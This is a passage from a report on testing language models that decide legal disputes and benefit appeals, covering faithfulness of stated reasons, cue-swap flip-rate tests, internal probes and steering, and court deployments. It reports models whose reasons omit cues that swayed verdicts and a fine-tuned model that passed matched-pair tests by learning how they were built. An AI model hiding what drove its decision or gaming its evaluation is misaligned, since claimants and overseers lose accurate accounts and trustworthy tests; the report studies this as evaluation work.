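| Ethnicity, factual answers | Qwen3-235B | 3 points | 2% | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the dates in its reasons for choosing between stories, although the dates decided most of its verdicts. Averaged over all labels and models, verdicts shifted by about 18 points for factual answers, with a 10% acknowledgement rate, and by 23 points for stories, with a 2% rate. The reasons were therefore less informative in the more subjective task. Hard legal questions may resemble the stories in this way, though that is a guess. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier paper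 that used the same two measures, found no acknowledgements.

The last row of the table shows that a model can also mention a cue without using it. Qwen3's reasons often referred to the author's ethnicity, but its choices hardly changed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly notes that a model may repeat a hint inserted into a question only to reject it. The study therefore used another model to look for acknowledgements that the hint had influenced the answer. That model agreed with human readers on 80% of a sample of 100, so its error rate is large compared with acknowledgement rates of a few per cent.

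The paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair point about Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment. Its prompt asked for a brief explanation of why one text was better, which invited comments on the text alone. The argument is less persuasive for legal decisions, because a losing party relies on the reasons to learn what decided the case.

### When the reasons name the right law

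No one seems to have run this test on a model deciding legal disputes. The closest example is Yao and colleagues' games shop, where records of earlier refund approvals swayed the model, but it cited them in its reasons in only one of six runs.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested whether models' verdicts depend on the legal authority named in their reasons, as they should. In one task, seven open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) read the facts of a human-rights case and decided whether there was a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The researchers then kept the facts the same but asked about Article 3, which prohibits torture. The prompt told the models to name the law they relied on.

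Across this and three other tasks, the models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of answers. In the human-rights task, changing the article changed the verdict in 31% to 59% of cases. Merely rewording the question changed it in 14% to 23%, so the models were responding to the article, not just to a different prompt.

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is poor evidence that the verdict depends on it. That seems right, if only because a model that always names the authority when prompted will do so whether or not the authority affected its verdict. But the experiment is weaker evidence that the models neglected the law, because half the cases in each sample involved no violation of the first article. If the facts violated neither article, a perfect model would give the same verdict for both.

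The researchers recognised this problem and looked separately at cases where the right answer does change. In a task on confidentiality agreements, the models had to say whether a contract contained a particular obligation. Twelve cases per model had different right answers for the two obligations, and the verdict changed in 50% to 67% of them. A perfect model would score 100%, but these models were right only 58% to 77% of the time on the task as a whole. If a model has accuracy $a$ on each question and makes its errors independently, its two verdicts differ when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

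$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

For accuracies of 58% to 77%, this gives 51% to 65%. So ordinary mistakes could explain almost the whole shortfall, even if models don't tend to name an obligation and then ignore it.

In another task, the researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and asked which of five statements described the court's ruling. The answer changed in at most 22% of cases. They acknowledge that the surrounding text may already have contained everything the name would have added. A lawyer reading the same extract would probably give the same answer with or without the name.

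### What reasons can do for the person refused

Where the law requires a decision-maker to give reasons, those reasons still help Reyes. If the model's reasons misquote the regulations or omit her mother's illness, she can see the error and challenge it. But if they don't mention her surname or the order of the arguments, she can't treat that as evidence that these had no influence on the decision.

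Judges' written reasons can also omit what influenced their decisions. The federal judges in the war-crimes experiment wrote about precedent and policy, although the defendant's identity had affected their rulings. A tester can give a model the same file a thousand times with one detail changed, whereas a judge would remember the first reading. So an agency that uses a model has less excuse for relying on its written reasons alone.

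A true reason can also be incomplete in a way that harms the reader. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. Their assets are over the limit, and they also own a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualifies them. When asked to explain the refusal, Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. If the family spent its savings to get under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

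Let each $R$ be a smallest set of facts that is enough for refusal by itself, given what the person has asked for, and let $\Delta$ be the facts cited in the explanation that the person could change. Changing those facts can reverse the decision only if

$$\Delta \cap R \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } R.$$

The explanation has to include something from every independent ground of refusal. Citing only the assets addresses one ground but not the other.

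Arunkumar V applied this test to 141,750 explanations by 20 models, covering software permissions, welfare and student aid. In 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one correct reason, a person who fixed everything cited would still have been refused. Recent commercial models did much better, giving usable explanations for 92% to 99% of refusals that had several grounds. But for refusals with four or more independent grounds, six of the nine set-ups with reasoning switched on fell below 80%. Asking the model to list every rule helped all the open models that had room to improve.

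In that study, fixed rules made the decision and the models only explained it, so the researchers could calculate every ground exactly. Nobody can do that for a model's own ruling on whether an excuse was reasonable. If the council tells Reyes she lost because her mother lived in another town, she can't be sure she would have kept her licence if her mother had lived next door. A tester can check by changing where the mother lives and running the file again.

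### Which words push the verdict

The second approach is to look for influences that the model's stated reasons may leave out. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), an early attempt to do this with legal models, assigns part of the model's score for a verdict to each combination of words in the file.

The researchers choose ten phrases from a case and hide them in every possible combination, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ versions. For each version they record a score $v$ that rises with the probability the model gives to a verdict such as "Assault". The effect of two phrases acting together is the part of the score that neither produces alone:

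$$I_{ab} = v(\text{both}) - v(a \text{ only}) - v(b \text{ only}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

Suppose the score is 0 with both phrases hidden, 0.5 with only "chased" visible, 0.3 with only "with an axe" visible, and 1.5 with both. The combination contributes 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.7. The same pattern of adding and subtracting works for larger sets. The full method also measures combinations in which any one of several phrases is enough to produce the effect.

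Sixteen legal experts and volunteers sorted the phrases into those relevant to the charge, those irrelevant to it, and "forbidden" ones, such as descriptions of what someone else did. The researchers then calculated what share of the total effect, ignoring plus and minus signs, came from legally acceptable phrases. They tested two general models and two legal ones, SaulLM for English and BAI-Law for Chinese. Legally acceptable phrases accounted for less than half of the total effect, even when the verdict was correct.

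In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. SaulLM correctly gave "Assault" as the verdict for Andy. The words "slightly injured" and "bit" added 0.47 and 0.33 to the score, as they should. But "with a shovel", which describes Bob's weapon, added 0.93, and "death" subtracted 1.04. Only 41.5% of the total effect counted as acceptable, and the share was only slightly higher for BAI-Law, at 44.5%.

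In another case, two men robbed Andy, whom the file described as a judge, and SaulLM correctly answered "Robbery". The phrase "a judge" added 0.19 to the score. When the researchers made Andy a volunteer or a programmer, the answer changed to "Not mentioned", but "a lawyer" and "a policeman" left it unchanged. This is the paper's most convincing result, because an ordinary edit to the file confirmed the influence that the attribution had suggested. However, it is only one case, on a small model that is now old.

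The overall percentages are harder to interpret. The researchers cite a proof that their combinations reproduce the model's score for all 1,024 versions. But the formula has as many adjustable weights as there are versions, so it would fit any set of scores, including random ones. The exact fit is therefore not evidence of how the model reached its scores. The finding that a few combinations account for most of the score is better evidence of a real pattern.

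Ignoring whether effects are positive or negative also exaggerates the problem. In the assault case, the forbidden words "with a shovel", "death" and "injuring" together contributed 0.93 − 1.04 + 0.19 = 0.08, a small push towards the correct verdict. The effect of a single word is measured largely on versions of the file with the other nine phrases hidden. A person who read "death" but not "with a shovel" might wonder whether Andy was the killer, too.

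### Looking for legal concepts in the activations

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) asked whether these numbers contain the concepts that lawyers use. They took 26 factors from CATO, a research system for arguing from past trade-secret cases. The factors include that the defendant signed a confidentiality agreement, that the owner took no security measures, and that the secret could be discovered by taking the product apart (reverse engineering).

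The researchers used models to write and label nearly 8,000 short passages, most illustrating one factor. People checked a sample of 220 and agreed with the labels on 217. The researchers ran the passages through three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B, and recorded the activations about a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each model's layers. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to detect whether a passage contained a given factor.

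They scored the probe by the probability that it ranks a random passage containing the factor above a random passage without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On passages not used in training, for every factor in every model, the probe at the best layer scored at least 0.998. They also used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the activations as thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. The best single feature for each factor scored between 0.86 and 1.00. Five randomly chosen features averaged only 0.53 to 0.58, so the high scores depended on finding the right features.

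A classifier given only the words and word pairs in the passages also scored almost perfectly. The probes may therefore have detected phrases such as "no access controls" rather than a legal concept. A better test would keep the wording and change the legal facts, for example by having someone other than the owner take the security measures. The features may also miss distinctions that the law makes. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature best predicted both whether someone could reverse-engineer the product and whether the defendant had done so, which the catalogue treats as separate questions.

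The models read the passages but didn't decide any cases, so the experiment didn't test whether changing a factor's representation changes a decision. Zhang and Ashley leave suppressing or amplifying a feature to future work.

### Information present and information used

Finding a factor in a model's activations doesn't show that its decision depends on that factor. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe could read the right answer to questions about cause and effect from models' activations at least 94% of the time. The models also chose correctly almost every time between options labelled A and B. But they confidently gave the wrong yes-or-no answer to some questions of the same kind. The answer format affected whether the models used the information in their activations.

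*Represented but misread* (2026) finds that post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, changes how models "read out what they represent". Zhang and Ashley's three models had not been post-trained, so a court's AI assistant might use the same factors differently.

To go beyond a probe, researchers change the activations and check whether the answer changes. The usual method, steering, adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) applied steering to mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name suggested a Black or a White person. Gemma-3-12B approved both groups at the same rate, but its activations differed between them, and the gap widened through most of the layers. Adding a multiple of the average difference between the groups' activations at certain layers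 reversed nearly all the tested decisions in one direction but few in the other.

This does not show that the model was using race. The multiples ranged from 5 to 40, so even the smallest push was five times the average difference that the names produced. Che and Li (2026) explain in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* that a large enough push may activate parts of the model that play no role in its normal operation. They re-examined a published feature that makes a model decline questions about unfamiliar people and films. Pushing the feature far beyond its usual range did make the model decline, but setting it to values that occur naturally had little effect.

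Che and Li instead copy a feature's value from one real input to another. Suppose Reyes wins 80% of runs when the file mentions her children and 50% when it doesn't. A tester keeps the children in the file but gives the suspected internal feature the value it had without them. If her win rate drops to 56%, the feature accounts for

$$\frac{80 - 56}{80 - 50} = 0.8$$

of the effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature. A low score would be less conclusive, because other parts of the model may carry the same information and make up for the change. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) used a similar swap on university admissions, and checked whether replacing the internal signal for race gave the same output as changing the applicant's name. No one seems to have tried it on a judge model and a hard legal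 question.

Tripathy and Buckmann had one model repeatedly rewrite another model's prompt. Some of the rewritten prompts produced bias against applicants with Black-associated names without openly asking for it. This matters to a court because a model that passes a name-swap test under one prompt may fail it under another.

### What closed models rule out

Probes, steering and swaps all need access to the model's activations. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't provide that access for their leading commercial models, so an outside tester can only change the input and read the output, including the stated reasons. Some services also report the probability of each word, as Scher's work with GPT-4 Turbo shows. A tester could use those probabilities for a rough version of the hidden-phrase method, but that would still only test how the model responds to inputs.

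A court could choose an open-weight model to be able to inspect its internals, but that model might make worse decisions. In Suttle and Lillis's one-sided trials, DeepSeek chat and Qwen3-32B gave way to a single argument far more often than the large commercial models did. Being able to inspect a model is a weak reason to accept one that is so much easier to sway, at least until someone shows that an internal test catches errors in legal decisions that input tests miss. A court with enough buying power could instead require the developer of a commercial model to run the internal tests and let an independent examiner check the results.

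## Putting the tests together for a particular system

A tester who can't inspect a closed model's internals can still learn a lot by changing the input and counting how many decisions change. Nevada's employment agency has done some testing on a tool for unemployment-benefit appeals. The agency worked with Google on the tool, which was close to launch in March 2026, according to Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) explains that the tool compares a hearing transcript with past cases and the law, then recommends a decision to an official. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the agency tried the tool on old appeals and found that it sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents. The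 agency's director said the agency had fixed both faults.

Google's contract required state workers to judge the tool's decisions correct nine times out of ten. A tool could meet that standard and still change its ruling in up to one appeal in five when someone changed an irrelevant detail such as the claimant's surname. When two versions of the same appeal get different rulings, exactly one ruling is wrong, so a tool that is wrong 10% of the time could flip on up to 20% of pairs.

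The procedure below uses a simpler, invented system in which a model decides benefit appeals from the documents alone. Dana Reyes has lost her stall and claims a benefit. The agency stops her payments because she missed an interview "without good reason". She appeals in writing, saying that her mother had a fall on the morning of the interview. The agency expects the model to decide 100,000 such appeals a year.

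### Choosing the files and sorting the cues

The agency first draws a random sample of closed appeals, say 200. Real files contain contradictory dates and half-completed forms that invented cases usually lack, and they are less likely than published judgments to be in a model's training data.

The agency then adds 100 close cases, where irrelevant cues probably matter most. Because there are no split votes to identify these cases, two lawyers can independently decide a larger batch without seeing the original results, and the agency can keep the files on which they disagree.

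Weighting ordinary and close files by their shares of the real caseload keeps the extra close cases from distorting the overall flip rate. If a cue flips the decision in 2% of ordinary files and 20% of close ones, and close files make up a tenth of the real caseload, the expected flip rate in use is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. Pooling the 300 files without weighting would give 8%, because a third of them are close.

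Before anyone runs the model, several lawyers separately list the features that might affect a decision and classify each one. For Reyes's file, the list might include these:

| Change to the file | Class | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Her surname becomes Clarke | Irrelevant | Same decision |
| The agency's reply comes before her letter | Irrelevant | Same decision |
| The file mentions two small children and no savings | Contested | Report any change, but don't count it as an error |
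| A record shows she was in hospital herself, which the regulations always accept | Relevant and decisive | She wins |
| She appealed after a deadline that nobody can extend | Relevant and decisive | She loses |

If the lawyers disagree about a cue, it counts as contested. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar safeguard for models that grade scientific claims. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict, and at least 75% of them had to agree, because a model that made this decision would be helping to grade itself. The agency should also date and keep the list. Otherwise, a tester who finds that the cue about children affects the decisions could reclassify it as relevant afterwards.

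### Building the pairs

For each cue, the tester finds the sentences that contain it, which Hu and colleagues call "trigger sentences", and changes only those. The tester gives the model each version in a separate conversation.

The tester should run each cue in both directions, for example by adding a mention of children to files that have none and removing it from files that do. This separates the effect of the cue from the effect of editing, since an inserted sentence may stand out because it fits the file badly. Let $e$ be the effect of the cue on the win rate and $a$ the effect of editing. If the cue has the same effect in both groups of files, adding it changes the win rate by $a + e$ and removing it changes the rate by $a - e$. If adding children raises the win rate by 6 points and removing them lowers it by 2, then $e$ is 4 points and $a$ is 2.

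Lawyers then check that the edits changed only what they were supposed to. With 300 files and 30 cues there are 9,000 pairs, and checking them all would take 300 hours at two minutes each. They could instead check every pair involving a decisive fact and a random 100 pairs for each simple edit, such as a changed surname. If they find no faults in the 100 pairs for an edit, the true fault rate for that edit is probably below 3%.

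### Facts that must change the decision

A positive control is an edit that should change the result. It helps detect a model that looks steady because it always rules for the agency. Adding the hospital record should change the result in appeals the model refuses, and adding the missed deadline should change it in appeals the model allows. The agency needs both controls, because a model that always refuses would pass every deadline test.

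Steadiness alone is weak evidence. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested seven models as graders, set to be comparably steady. The graders kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't matter, but changed them after only 31.9% of those that should. They would have scored very well on a test that used only irrelevant cues. The task was not legal, so these rates do not carry over to benefit appeals.

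*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also pairs both kinds of edit, in Chinese criminal law, and its list could help an agency write its own. Its controls change a person's intent, the amount stolen, or whether an exception such as self-defence applies. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its answer when such facts changed.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases in *PROSE*. In each pair, the facts establish the charge in one version, and a single changed condition means they don't in the other. Criminal-law annotators inspected a sample. The researchers also took case files from other collections and removed either the decisive evidence or everything except the accusation. Qwen3-8B, a small model, still found the charge established in 63% of these files from one collection and 85% from another.

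They then trained a version of Qwen on the matched pairs. It scored almost 99% on new pairs of the same type, but classified the charge as established in 94% to 97% of the files that lacked evidence. It had apparently learned to recognise how the researchers constructed the pairs. A supplier could produce the same result, deliberately or not, by training on an agency's test files. The agency should therefore keep its test files secret and construct its controls in more than one way. Wang and colleagues also included shortened files that still had enough evidence, so that a model couldn't pass by treating every short file as weak.

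Another control checks the reasons the model gives. If its stated reason for refusing Reyes is that she gave no proof of her mother's fall, the tester adds proof and runs the file again. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reports a similar test on models that match patients to clinical trials. After the researchers removed the stated reasons for rejection, the best of the ordinary language-model set-ups reversed its decision in only 65% of cases. Some of the other patients may have been ineligible for a reason the model had not mentioned, but a benefit claimant would also want to know about any such reason.

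### Flip rate and direction

Suppose the agency runs 200 pairs in which the surname changes from one like Reyes to one like Clarke. Ten decisions flip in the claimant's favour and four flip against. The flip rate is 14 in 200, or 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 11%.

To test whether the flips favour one surname, the tester asks how often chance would produce so uneven a split. If surnames have no effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $n$ flips, of which the larger group contains $m$, the exact two-sided probability is

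$$p = 2\sum_{i=m}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\frac{1}{2^n}.$$

For 10 flips against 4, $p$ is about 0.18, so the test gives no good evidence that the flips favour one name over the other. If 20 flips favoured Clarke and 4 favoured Reyes, $p$ would be about 0.0015, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The flip rate itself needs comparing with repeat disagreement. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, worked out the relationship for models that make clinical decisions. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be repeat disagreement without and with the cue, and let $\delta$ be the change in the probability of a given decision. For each case, the expected flip rate is

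$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_0 + f_1) + \delta^2.$$

Squaring makes small effects very hard to detect. Suppose claimants in a group of close cases win 50% of runs when named Reyes and 60% when named Clarke. Two runs of the same case with the name Reyes disagree 50% of the time, and so do a run with Reyes and a run with Clarke. The flip rate therefore shows no effect from the surname. But 30% of pairs flip towards Clarke and only 20% towards Reyes, so the direction test would detect the bias with enough pairs.

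The direction test, in turn, can miss a cue that pushes different cases in opposite directions, as argument order probably did with GPT-5-nano. The agency therefore needs both measures. It also needs repeat runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that noise can't be calculated from one run per condition. It uses three, which would be a sensible minimum here.

A cue may affect decisions even if a test finds no flips. If the true flip rate is $r$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ pairs is $(1-r)^n$. For 300 pairs, this is about 5% when $r$ is 1%. So an agency that finds no flips in 300 pairs can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%, which could still mean up to about 1,000 changed decisions in 100,000. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs without a flip.

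### How many cases, runs and cues

Running 15 cases a hundred times each gives 1,500 decisions, but they still cover only 15 cases. If one appeal in ten involves a sick relative, there is a 21% chance that 15 random appeals include none. In that event, repeating the runs won't show how the model treats such appeals.

Repeat runs also tend to resemble one another. If $\rho$ is the correlation between runs on the same case, $k$ cases with $n$ runs each are worth about

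$$\frac{kn}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent decisions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on programming tasks. At those values, 1,500 runs on 15 cases are worth only 16 to 25 independent decisions. Suttle and Lillis also relied on 15 cases, though they varied the arguments between trials. The correlation may be lower for the effect of a cue than for the decisions themselves.

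In an early experiment with four patient cases, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that their main model's repeated answers differed 13.6% of the time, and two of the six types of decision never changed. With 16 cases the figure was 8.7%, and all six types changed at least occasionally. On a general-knowledge test, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance to differences between questions. An agency with money left after three runs per file should usually spend it on more files. The analysis should count each file once, according to whether the claimant won more runs with the edit or without it.

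The number of files the agency needs depends on the smallest bias it wants to detect. Suppose 10% of pairs flip and the cue shifts the overall win rate by 5 points, so that 7.5% flip one way and 2.5% the other. About 310 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. For a shift of 2 points, the agency needs nearly 2,000 pairs.

These calculations are easy to get wrong. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) states that 50 pairs give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% flip rate from a 5% baseline. But its exact test would require at least six flips, and a model with a true flip rate of 10% has only a 38% chance of producing that many in 50 pairs. Reaching 80% would take around 180 pairs.

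Testing many cues creates false alarms. If none of 30 cues has any effect, tests at the 5% significance level should still flag one or two, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 79% if the tests are independent. The simplest correction divides 5% by 30, so a cue needs a $p$ below 0.0017. The 20-to-4 result would just pass. The stricter level also doubles the number of pairs needed to detect a 5-point shift, to about 630.

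Basu and Chakraborty used a less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, for their 330 tests. The tester ranks the $p$-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05 divided by the number of tests. The cue with that $p$-value and all cues with smaller ones count as findings. On average, at most about 5% of the findings should be false. This method suits a first screening, provided the agency confirms the flagged cues on new files.

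Running the tests would cost far less than the lawyers' time. With one original and thirty edited versions of each of 300 files, running every version three times produces 27,900 decisions. The system in *Which Changes Matter?* makes about ten model calls per case, which together cost 8 US cents, so this many decisions would cost about $2,300.

### Testing the whole system

The agency should test the whole system together, as claimants will encounter it, including the system prompt (the standing instructions), the search for past cases and the program that reads the answer. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports that Nevada's design retrieves unemployment law and previous appeals from a database. Testers who use closed appeals in such a system must first remove them from the database, because otherwise the search may return the test case itself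 with its outcome.

The tester should also record what the search returns for each version. If changing Reyes to Clarke brings up different past cases, the search may be causing the flip, even if the model ignores surnames. Running both versions with the same retrieved cases will show whether the flip disappears.

Some systems might handle several appeals in one conversation to save money. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites work by Temkit in which favourable or unfavourable earlier turns shifted 12 models' later judgments of an unchanged item. If the agency plans to process appeals this way, it should test whether the appeals handled before Reyes's affect her chances.

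### Why another model's results will not do

It would be risky for an agency to rely on a published test of a similar model, as an experiment by Rizner and Krzus (2025) shows. They asked five models whether a business should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side would be fully compensated. Rizner reports 158,388 decisions in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*. With the basic prompt, GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time, a Gemini Pro model 71.3%, and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. All five models correctly calculated the point at which breach became profitable, so arithmetic errors don't explain the differences.

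The models also responded differently to changes in the contract and the prompt. A clause that fixed the compensation in advance raised recommendations to breach by 8.9 points on average, but by 19.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Telling the model to act as the client's attorney raised them by 24.4 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and lowered them by 21.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The instruction had no effect on GPT-5, but this isn't evidence of robustness, because GPT-5 was already recommending breach every time.

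These models gave business advice rather than deciding cases, and newer ones have since replaced them. Rizner also works for Filevine, the legal-technology company that published the study. But the gaps are far too large to be due to chance, and they concern a question that contract scholars dispute, much like a contested standard in a benefits case. Changing the model supplier could reverse the advice a firm gets or the decision a benefit claimant gets.

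Models from the same supplier can differ too. Basu and Chakraborty swapped names, credentials and phrasing in 300 short scenarios per model, covering lending, hiring, sentencing and other decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its decision in 1.3% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 6.0%. They compared every model with a single noise baseline of about 5%, which is too high for Opus 4.6 because random variation and the cues together changed only 1.3% of its decisions.

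Model size doesn't predict noise either. Bellibatlu and colleagues found repeat disagreement between 2.5% and 23.7% across six models, and the two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of the range.

A change to the model, the prompt, the database or the settings therefore requires a new test. The agency can run the old and new versions on the same files and have lawyers review every appeal whose usual result changed. Attempts to reduce bias also need testing. Basu and Chakraborty had models extract the facts, then used fixed rules to make the decision. This lowered the flip rate for seven of nine models but raised GPT-5.2's from 3.7% to 6.2%.

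Suppliers may also change a hosted service without changing the model's name. Bellibatlu and colleagues received 48 different system identifiers from one service in 400 calls at temperature zero. Some of these may reflect harmless differences between machines, but an agency can't tell which ones from outside. The agency's contract should fix the version and require notice of changes, and the agency should rerun a small set of files every week in case the service changes anyway.

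### What flip rate to accept

The body legally responsible for the appeals is a good choice to decide what counts as passing, after hearing from claimants' representatives. The supplier should not decide, and neither should the officials whose project depends on a pass. The responsible body should publish the limits before the test, since almost any result can look acceptable to people who have already paid for the system.

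The agency could judge the model against the officials it would replace. If two officials disagree on 15% of files and two runs of the model disagree on 5%, rejecting the model for any inconsistency would leave claimants with a less consistent process. But the agency would first have to measure its officials. An official shown both versions of a file might remember the first, so the agency would have to assign the versions to different officials at random and compare how often claimants win. Detecting a 5-point gap this way could take about 1,600 decisions per version, compared with 310 pairs for the model.

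The other standard is a rate of zero. This is more appropriate for a cue like ethnicity, since a claimant who lost her appeal because of her surname has a complaint even if officials would have treated her worse. A model also applies the same bias to all 100,000 appeals, whereas a prejudiced official affects one caseload, and another official may lean the other way. No finite test can prove a rate of zero, but the agency can adopt zero as its aim and publish the largest effect that its test could have missed.

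It is probably best to use both standards, for different cues. Human performance is a fair comparison for random variation. For surnames and other signs of a protected group, any confirmed effect in one direction should stop the launch, however small. The upper confidence limit on the effect should also be below a figure that the responsible body is willing to defend, stated as the number of people affected. The agency can tolerate little effect from argument order, because it can run each case in both orders and send it to an official if the results differ.

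Someone has to decide how a contested cue should affect decisions before anyone can judge whether its flip rate is right. For example, if the model allows more appeals when claimants mention children, the agency has to decide whether "good reason" includes a parent's circumstances, write the answer into its guidance, and test whether the model follows it.

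## Letting a model decide first in courts and agencies

Courts have begun to use language models on real cases, but no published account of these systems seems to describe a test like the one proposed for Dana Reyes's benefit appeal. In all of these systems a human signs the decision, but they differ in whether the human or the model assesses the case first, which may affect how independent the human's decision is.

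### Who goes first in current systems

In early 2026, half a dozen civil judges in Los Angeles County began using Learned Hand, a program that summarises motions (requests for a ruling) and drafts tentative rulings in the judge's writing style. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* reports that judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it. The pilot costs a little over $300,000 and runs into early 2027. The Michigan Supreme Court uses the same program to review applications for permission to appeal, and the company's chief executive, Shlomo Klapper, says courts in ten states use it. The program checks each sentence of a draft order against the sources it cites. This check can catch an invented precedent, but it can't detect whether the ruling would have gone the other way if the arguments had come in a different order.

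In Shenzhen, China, judges make a preliminary decision before a language model drafts the reasons for it. Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026) interviews Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has studied the city's system since its early days. The model first summarises the facts and the disputed issues and suggests questions for the hearing. After the judge's preliminary decision, it drafts the reasons, and the judge revises them. The courts say the system has contributed to more than 600,000 cases since June 2024, but this total does not separate cases in which the model drafted the reasons from those in which it only summarised the file. China's Supreme People's Court is trying the system in 23 courts before a national launch.

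The American Arbitration Association (AAA) gives its model the largest role. In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private decision-maker, rather than a court, decide their dispute. The model analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts the whole award, which a human arbitrator then revises and issues, according to the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. Both parties must opt in, and the service began with two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. Its developers trained the model on more than 1,500 past awards and refined it with feedback from construction lawyers and arbitrators, according to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*.

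Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals also recommends a decision before an official makes one. A more limited system helps with default judgments, which a court can give against a defendant who never responds. The court still has to check that the plaintiff has met certain legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that recommends an answer on each requirement and quotes the filings that support it. These questions have right answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy. Reviewers who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those without it. On requirements that involved a long search through documents, errors fell by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

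### A field trial with 1,559 judges

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and more than two million pending cases. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) gave trial judges there an assistant called JudgeGPT, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, it searches about 129,000 judgments and statutes and adds the ten best-matching passages to the prompt.

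The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 volunteer judges, about half of the country's trial judges, to three groups. The largest, with 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT and six evening lectures on how to use it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took the general course without JudgeGPT. The lectures increased use. Over 40 weeks, judges who attended them sent more than 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 for those given JudgeGPT and the general course.

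Court statistics cover whole districts rather than individual judges, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who were in the first wave of lectures, in March 2024. That year, a district with the median share (about 20%) resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases than a district with none, an increase equal to 6.3% of the average district's total.

The assistant alone probably does not explain an effect this large. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each resolved about 32% more cases. Judges reported deciding 115 cases a month on average, so each would have closed about 36 extra cases a month using roughly 22 prompts. The two smaller groups took their course in 2025, after these court statistics end, so they cannot be used as a comparison. Each district's share of judges in the first wave also depended partly on how many had volunteered there,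 which was not randomised. Districts with keener judges might have sped up anyway, although the researchers found that the districts were similar beforehand and had followed similar trends.

The appeal rate did not rise with the extra cases. It was less than 1% lower in districts with more trained judges, and this difference was no longer statistically significant after the strictest corrections. The figures also cover only appeals to another judge within the same court. Reversals by the High Courts would be better evidence of error, but they will take years to appear.

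The researchers used a GPT model to compare the quality of the judges' writing before and after the training. It picked the later opinion as better in about 59% of pairs from judges who had attended the lectures and 42% of pairs from the control group. Its choices matched the pooled view of two Pakistani lawyers 71% of the time, about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. But another GPT model may have helped write some of the text it was grading, and some models rate text from their own family more highly.

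The bias check covered only the language of the opinions. A model scored it for hostility to women and favour towards Islam, and the training had no detectable effect on either. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out every form of biased decision. A judge could write in neutral language and still rule differently because of a party's name.

In the chat logs, nearly 60% of judges' prompts asked JudgeGPT to explain law or procedure. About a fifth asked it to write up something the judge had apparently already decided. Another fifth asked it to assess the right outcome, supply the reasoning, or write an opinion or order with little input from the judge. So some judges let the model decide first, although its designers had intended it as an assistant.

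The table summarizes the systems. "None reported" means that no such test appears in the published accounts, though one may have been done privately.

| System | What the model produces | Who forms a view first | What testers or operators checked | Test with irrelevant cues |
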